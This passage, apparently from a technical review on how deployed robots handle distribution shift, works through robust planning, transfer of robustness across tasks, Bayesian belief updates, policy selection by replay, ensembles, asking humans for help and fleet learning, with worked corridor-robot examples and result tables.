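The minimum is over the probabilities that U allows for that state and action. Moving a share σ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one gives this minimum. If σ is zero, no probability moves, and the equation becomes the ordinary one.

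At the junction, a probability of σ can shift from the right corridor to the wrong one. The predictor is 90% accurate in familiar buildings, so going straight in takes an average of 14 + 40σ metres in the worst case. Looking first always takes 16 metres.

| Size of the set (σ) | Worst accuracy | Worst average for going straight in | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 14 m | enter |
| 0.03 | 87% | 15.2 m | enter |
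| 0.05 | 85% | 16 m | either |
| 0.10 | 80% | 18 m | look |
| 0.30 | 60% | 26 m | look |

The size of the set determines how cautious the robot is. With any σ above 0.05, it looks at every junction and drives 16 m in every building. That is 2 m farther than before in familiar buildings and 10 m less in the new one, so it reduces the average distance if more than one junction in six is in a building like the new one. The robot does equally well in the new glass building with σ = 0.1, even though the set only includes that building if σ is at least 0.3.

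Caution seems to have little downside in the corridor because the robot can always travel 6 m to look. Many robots can't do this. When Li and colleagues penalised uncertainty too heavily, their four-legged robot mostly stood still. Planning for too large a set of conditions can have the same effect.

The robust Bellman equation can also make a robot more cautious than the engineers intended. To keep the problem solvable, Chi and colleagues choose the worst case separately for every state and action. Suppose the engineers know that exactly one of ten junctions has glass, but not which. A robot that went straight in at all ten would drive 9 × 12 + 32 = 140 m on average. But if the set allows glass at each junction separately, the worst case has glass at all ten, and going straight in would mean driving 320 m. The robot therefore looks at every junction and drives 160 m.

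Chi and colleagues report that, with this measure of distance, learning a robust policy takes about as many simulated trials as learning an ordinary one, or fewer. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it takes about a tenth as many. With some other measures, it can take many more. But all these trials come from the standard model, so they contain no information about how far the next building will differ from it, and the engineers have to choose σ themselves.

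Any guarantee also holds only within the set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no built-in guarantee of safety or stability for reinforcement learning without a model of the robot's motion. Some methods that learn such a model can guarantee that a robot stays within safe limits, but they rely on a bound on the model's error or on its probabilities. A shift that makes the error exceed the bound removes the guarantee.

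### Can a policy carry robustness over to new tasks?

Engineers can't demonstrate every task under every shift, so it matters whether a policy that learns to handle a moved camera in one task also handles it in another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this with π0.5 and five kinds of shift, each in a static and a runtime version. The policy trained on 800 demonstrations under these shifts and 800 ordinary ones, and was then tested under the same kinds of shift in eight tasks for which it had no shifted demonstrations.

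| Kind of shift | Before the extra training | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a new position | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 |
| Receiving object in a new position | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 |
| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| Robot in an unusual position | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% | 22.2 |

Robustness did transfer to other tasks, but very unevenly. More than two thirds of the average gain came from tests with obstacles, and without them it would be about 9 points. The policy probably learned to go around an obstacle, which is much the same whatever the robot is carrying. Moving the camera changes the relation between every image and every movement, and success in the camera tests remained low. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 57.1% of those tests without this training.

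The test was also easier than it may seem, because the ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, including the eight test tasks. Only the combination of task and shift was new. The comparison lacks a version of π0.5 that received the ordinary demonstrations alone, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on the tasks.

Another result in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* suggests that robustness to some shifts does not necessarily help with others. One version of OpenVLA-OFT was also trained on the shifted data from *LIBERO-Plus*, which include moved cameras and unusual starting poses. Under the static shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, its average success rate was 59.2%, compared with 59.3% for a similar version trained without those data. Under the runtime shifts, the averages were 63.8% and 64.3%.

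### Can the data ever be wide enough?

The argument for wider training is that if a robot has practised in enough kinds of places, few new places will lie far outside its training distribution. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has a section titled "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" and describes 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, compared with about 10,000 hours for π0.

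Training data may not need to contain every situation if a policy can combine what it has learned. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a VLA that folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other robots. It matched the success rate of experienced human operators who were using those arms for the task for the first time. In the training data, the developers found only two of their own recordings of a robot handling an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. When they asked the VLA to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the task, but it did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions.

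Rare conditions are the main reason to doubt that more data will be enough. Suppose 1% of deliveries involve one of 100 conditions that each occur once in 10,000 deliveries, another 1% involve one of 1,000 conditions that each occur once in 100,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the training data then covers roughly one more of these groups and reduces the share of unfamiliar deliveries by about one percentage point. If there are only a few such groups, enough data will cover nearly everything, but if the groups continue, each further percentage point requires ten times as much data as the one before.

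Combinations of shifts add many more conditions to train on. The 42 shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, and some policies that handled two shifts separately failed when both occurred together. A policy that could combine skills, as π0.7 sometimes does, would not need a demonstration of each combination, but these results show that current policies can't be relied on to combine skills this way.

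Generalist AI's evidence does not settle the question, because its scaling laws predict the error in a robot's next action, and the *Physical AI* review concludes that robotics still lacks a dependable link between this kind of error and success at a task. In tests with real sidewalk robots, the gains were more modest, and each doubling of the number of locations removed about 15% of the failures.

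## What can an agent do once it is already deployed and unsure?

Even a broadly trained delivery robot will eventually enter a building unlike those it learned from, and it can't retrain mid-delivery. It can still revise its beliefs about the building, switch to another policy, choose a more cautious plan or ask a person. Afterwards, its developers can use what happened to improve the policy. All of these options depend on something engineers prepared in advance.

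### Revising the belief about the building

The corridor robot that drove 26 m per junction in the glass building believed that its predictor was right 90% of the time, and no number of wrong turns changed that belief. Suppose its engineers instead let it consider two kinds of building. In the familiar kind the predictor is right 90% of the time, and in a glass-heavy kind it is right 60% of the time. If the robot gives the glass-heavy kind a probability of 5%, its expected accuracy at the first junction is

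0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 88.5%

This is above the 85% threshold, so it goes straight in. If that turns out to be a wrong turn, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the glass-heavy kind to

0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 17.4%

The expected accuracy falls to 84.8%, just below the threshold, so the robot looks at the next junction.

Looking also reveals whether the predictor was right, so the robot keeps learning whichever option it chooses. Each wrong prediction multiplies the odds that the building is the glass-heavy kind by four, and each right one reduces them by a third. If the errors are independent, the robot drives about 214 m on average over its first ten junctions in the glass building, compared with 260 m if it never changed its belief and 160 m if it always looked. Over the next ten junctions it drives about 180 m. In familiar buildings, considering the second possibility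 adds less than 1 m per ten junctions.

A robot that gives glass-heavy buildings zero probability will never come to believe it is in one, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of the evidence. The engineers therefore have to allow for the possibility in advance, though they don't need to know what is causing the predictor's errors. If mirrors were misleading the predictor, the robot would wrongly conclude that it was among glass walls, but it would still start looking. The method fails when the real problem calls for an action that makes sense in none of the buildings the robot considers. For example, looking more doesn't help if the doors are locked.

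Nobody can list every kind of building, so some learned methods describe the environment with a set of numbers that the agent infers as it acts. RefPlan, the method in *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), computes a probability distribution over these numbers from the agent's recent experience. It predicts a plan's outcome under several samples from that distribution and averages the predictions. It also lowers a plan's score when its separately trained models disagree about the outcome. The numbers probably can't represent a kind of variation that was missing from the training data, which is like assigning that variation zero probability.

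### Choosing among policies

A robot may have several trained policies without knowing which one suits the building. Paudel and Stein measured how much farther a robot travels with a poor choice, using two kinds of simulated office that differed only in their colours. One had grey hallways and yellow rooms, and the other had these colours swapped. In the offices with grey hallways, a subgoal planner trained there travelled an average of 443 units per trip, one trained on the swapped colours travelled 943, and an untrained optimistic planner travelled 449. Compared with the untrained planner, the right learned policy therefore reduced the distance by about 1%, while the wrong one more than doubled it. In the offices with swapped colours, the right policy reduced the distance by 11% and the wrong one increased it by 35%.

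The robot can find the best policy by trying them all, but it should not abandon a good one after a single unlucky trip. A standard method, the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) bandit, picks the policy π with the lowest value of

C̄(π) − c √(ln k / n(π))

Here C̄ is the policy's average cost so far, k is the number of trips the robot has made, n is the number it has made with this policy, and c sets how much to favour policies it has rarely tried. However, the robot may have to make several long, bad trips before it rules out a bad policy.

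Paudel and Stein reduce the number of bad trips by replaying each trip with the policies the robot did not use. The robot keeps the map it built and the images it took. A program then simulates another policy moving through that map and gives that policy's network the nearest stored image of each subgoal. This suits subgoal planners because their predictions depend little on where the robot stands. A policy that turns images directly into movements would need images from places the robot never visited.

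If the replayed policy enters space that the robot never saw, the program assumes that it finds the shortest possible route to the goal from there. The result is a lower bound on the distance the policy would have travelled. The robot averages these bounds with the costs of any real trips to get L(π), and picks the policy with the lowest value of

max( L(π), C̄(π) − c √(ln k / n(π)) )

The agent can therefore reject a policy without ever using it. In the corridor example, a robot that took four wrong turns at ten junctions can calculate afterwards that it drove 260 m and that looking every time would have taken 160 m.

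Over 100 trips, replay reduced *cumulative regret* by 67% to 96% compared with the ordinary bandit. Cumulative regret is the total extra distance travelled relative to always using the best policy. Most of the benefit came early. In the offices with grey hallways, the average distance after ten trips was 454 units with replay and 648 without it. After 100 trips, the averages were 445 and 470.

The large reductions in the offices required the further assumption that unseen space never contains a shortcut, or contains one only half the time. Offices often have connected hallways, so the assumption can be false and lead the robot to reject a good policy. With the optimistic bound, which is always valid, regret in the offices fell by only 12% to 14%.

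Paudel and colleagues later applied replay to robots that search homes for objects with advice from a language model. The robot chose among nine strategies, which used different models, prompts and planners. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with different prompts, although the two prompts contained the same information in different words. Once the robot has found an object, it can work out how far it would have travelled to the same place under each of the other strategies. Choosing strategies with these estimates lowered cumulative regret by 33.8% and the average distance by 6.5% over 100 searches. The replay assumes that the object was nowhere else, so it can make a strategy look worse than it is if the home has a second one. In a real apartment, the robot averaged 15.2 m per search with replay and 17.0 m without it, but over only five searches.

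Choosing among policies can't help if none of them suits the building. The damage is smaller if one of the options is a planner that doesn't rely on learning, as it would have been in the recoloured offices. The robot also has to stay in one kind of building long enough for its past trips to help predict the next one.

### Planning when models disagree

A robot that must act immediately can compare the predictions of an ensemble of networks. Suppose nine of its ten networks favour the left corridor and one favours the right. Going left takes 10 m if the nine are correct and 50 m if the one is correct, while looking first takes 16 m. If the robot treats each network as equally likely to be correct, it goes left, because that takes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 m on average. If it plans for the worst case among the networks, it looks first, because going left could take 50 m. If all ten networks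 share a mistake, the robot enters the wrong corridor under either rule.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested both rules on a simulated car in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* They trained several networks to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a given path in the current scene. Their method, *robust imitative planning*, then searches for a path that leads toward the goal and is likely according to either the average or the lowest of the networks' estimates. The training town had no hills, roundabouts or unusual turns. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation in places with these features.

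| How the car rated a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest rating of several networks | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average rating | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Lowest rating | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

In the second row, a car that relied on the most favourable of several networks did worse than a single network on two of the three tasks, so having several networks is not enough. Averaging and planning for the worst case both helped, but each row rests on only 40 to 70 trials per task, too few to show which is better. The car still failed at most roundabouts. Caution can rule out a path that one network rates badly, but it doesn't help when none of the networks has learned the skill needed.

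Training and running several networks also takes a lot of computation, as *Mimir* (2025), a later driving paper, points out. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) instead uses a single *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow an action. It runs the model repeatedly with different random inputs and treats the predictions as an ensemble. This takes less computation, but the differences between predictions may reflect chance in the world rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

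*EpicWorldModel* also uses disagreement to find where exploring would be most informative. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, Plan2Explore, that rewards an agent during training for going where its models disagree. Disagreement can therefore be a reason to avoid a place or to investigate it, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. The delivery robot can investigate safely from its viewing spot, but driving a car into a flood to find out how deep it is would be dangerous.

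Some robots respond to uncertainty by switching to a simpler planner. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a robot that uses its learned policy when the people around it are arranged in ways that were common in training, and otherwise switches to a hand-designed collision-avoidance method. In *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), a network divides control between learned planners and a rule-based one, partly according to how uncertain the previous plan was. The rule-based planner uses the raw sensor observations, so errors in the learned description of the scene don't affect it. However, the network that divides control may also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions.

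A robot that reacts to everything unfamiliar will often be needlessly cautious. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, give the example of a robot that trained under white ceilings and now drives under black ones. Their method turns an unfamiliar image into several similar images of the kind the robot trained on, and predicts for each whether the robot will collide. If the predictions agree, the unfamiliar part probably doesn't matter. If they differ, a cautious planner can slow down. In simulation and on data from a remote-control car, this gave a better trade-off between avoiding crashes and letting the robot drive itself. The method assumes that the new scene contains the same kinds of things as the old ones and only looks different.

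A general-purpose vision-language model can guide the choice between action chunks proposed by a VLA, so no critic has to be trained. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), the vision-language model sketches a path across the first camera image. The VLA π0 then proposes five chunks at a time, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. This improved π0's performance without further training. But the path stays fixed for the whole task, so if the target moves, the comparison favours chunks that reach for its old position. The robot also has to carry out one of the five chunks even if all of them are bad.

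### Asking for help

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced, was an early system that let a robot reject all the options it had generated. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
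4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

For instance, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and two bowls are on the counter, both options may pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one. The engineers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using about 400 scenarios with known answers. This method, which the detectors described earlier used to limit false alarms, here guarantees that the correct option passes the threshold at a chosen rate, such as 85%.

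In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct step in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot chose correctly in 62%. Even with help, it completed only about three quarters of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of a step but not the movements. With a weaker language model, KnowNo still chose correctly 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases, so a poor model can satisfy the guarantee by asking for help more often.

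The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and, like the detectors' limits on false alarms, it doesn't cover distribution shift. After a shift, the language model may assign high confidence to a single wrong step, and then the robot won't ask the person.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the movements that a robot's policy proposes, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several movements pass the calibrated threshold, the instruction is probably ambiguous and the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot requests more training, because an answer would not give it the missing skill.

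*INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to decide when a vision-language-action (VLA) model should request help, based on how the model's token probabilities change during a run. The network was most reliable when trained on detailed labels, although coarser labels were a practical substitute. Conformal prediction did less well in its experiments, and *INSIGHT* calls for methods designed for policies that act over many steps.

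### When stopping is unsafe and help is scarce

A robot that asks for help usually has to wait for the answer. A delivery robot can wait in an empty corridor, but a drone has to keep flying, and a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-step. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 m in the ten seconds that a remote worker might need to understand the scene. If it brakes in its lane instead, the car behind may hit it. To stop safely, it has to drive to a suitable place in the same conditions that made it unsure. It may therefore need to slow down while it is only slightly unsure and still has several places to stop.

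Stopped robots can also obstruct each other, as some Waymo cars did during San Francisco's blackout in December 2025. Stanford CIS noted that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote workers treat each car as independent.

If an agent asks for help when it is unsure, that help has to be available in the same conditions that make it unsure. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power failures, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, but a larger blackout overloaded them.

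The corridor robot would face the same problem. Suppose 12 robots share a remote worker who needs five seconds to pick a corridor, slightly less than the six seconds a robot needs for the 6 m detour at 1 m per second. Each robot reaches about four junctions a minute and asks for help whenever its glass detector raises an alarm. The detector that catches 80% of glass junctions raises an alarm at 17% of all junctions in familiar buildings. The robots would therefore send about eight requests a minute, and the worker can answer twelve.

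In the glass building, alarms occur at 59% of junctions. The worker still answers twelve requests a minute, so the fleet can pass only about 20 junctions a minute, and each robot takes 35 seconds per junction. If the robots looked for themselves every time, they would take 16 seconds. Asking is faster than looking in familiar buildings but much slower after the shift. A robot therefore needs an action that works without outside help, especially since a storm or power failure may also cut its connection.

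### Learning from deployment

A deployed agent can train on its own mistakes and on the answers people give it. Filos and colleagues also tested a version of their car that asked an expert for a path whenever its networks disagreed strongly, then trained on the answer immediately. Its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. But this kind of learning needs many examples and can make a network forget what it learned before. McAllister and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a robot might have to experience a catastrophe to learn from it.

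A fleet can spread this burden over many robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA with 16 two-armed robots on eight real-world tasks. Four involved restocking a grocery shop, and four were long tasks of three to five minutes, such as making tea or packing shoes. The policy first trained on demonstrations, earlier attempts that included failures, and recordings of people deliberately exploring what could go wrong. The robots then practised for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, and people stepped in when necessary. A central computer updated the policy with data from the whole fleet and regularly sent the new version to every robot.

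| Training method | Average score, all tasks | Average score, long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues' method before the four hours | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues' method after the four hours | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Practice helped most on the long tasks. Scores on these tasks are averaged over the steps, with half credit for an imperfect step, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean 91% of runs were flawless. If each of six steps independently succeeded 91% of the time, the robot would complete all six in 57% of runs.

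Part of the gain came from how the critic handled uncertainty. It predicted a range of values for each situation, and when that range was wide, training used a lower point in it. When the critic predicted a single value instead, the score on the long tasks after practice was 0.78. Wang and colleagues also mixed old recordings into every update and left the policy's vision and language network unchanged during practice, which probably reduced forgetting. They concede that their method does not explicitly model safety.

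A robot can also learn from its own successes without human help. Zhang and Shah retrained π0 on the successful runs that their path-checking method produced, and its performance in simulation improved by an average of 10%. This works poorly when the robot rarely succeeds. To collect 50 successful runs, a robot that succeeds half the time needs about 100 attempts, but one that succeeds 2% of the time needs about 2,500.

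The robots in Wang and colleagues' experiment were tested on the same eight tasks they had practised, so the results measure how much a fleet improves at familiar tasks. The first robot to meet a new condition still has to handle it with the old policy. Suppose a condition occurs once in 10,000 deliveries and each robot makes 20 deliveries a day. A single robot would meet it about once in 500 days, but a fleet of 1,000 would meet it about twice a day. If the developers need 50 examples, they could collect them within a month and use them to improve the policy for later deliveries.

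Robots can learn from each other about a new condition when they meet it at different times. A blackout affects every self-driving car in a city at once, before any of them can learn from the others, so what the fleet learns helps only in the next blackout.
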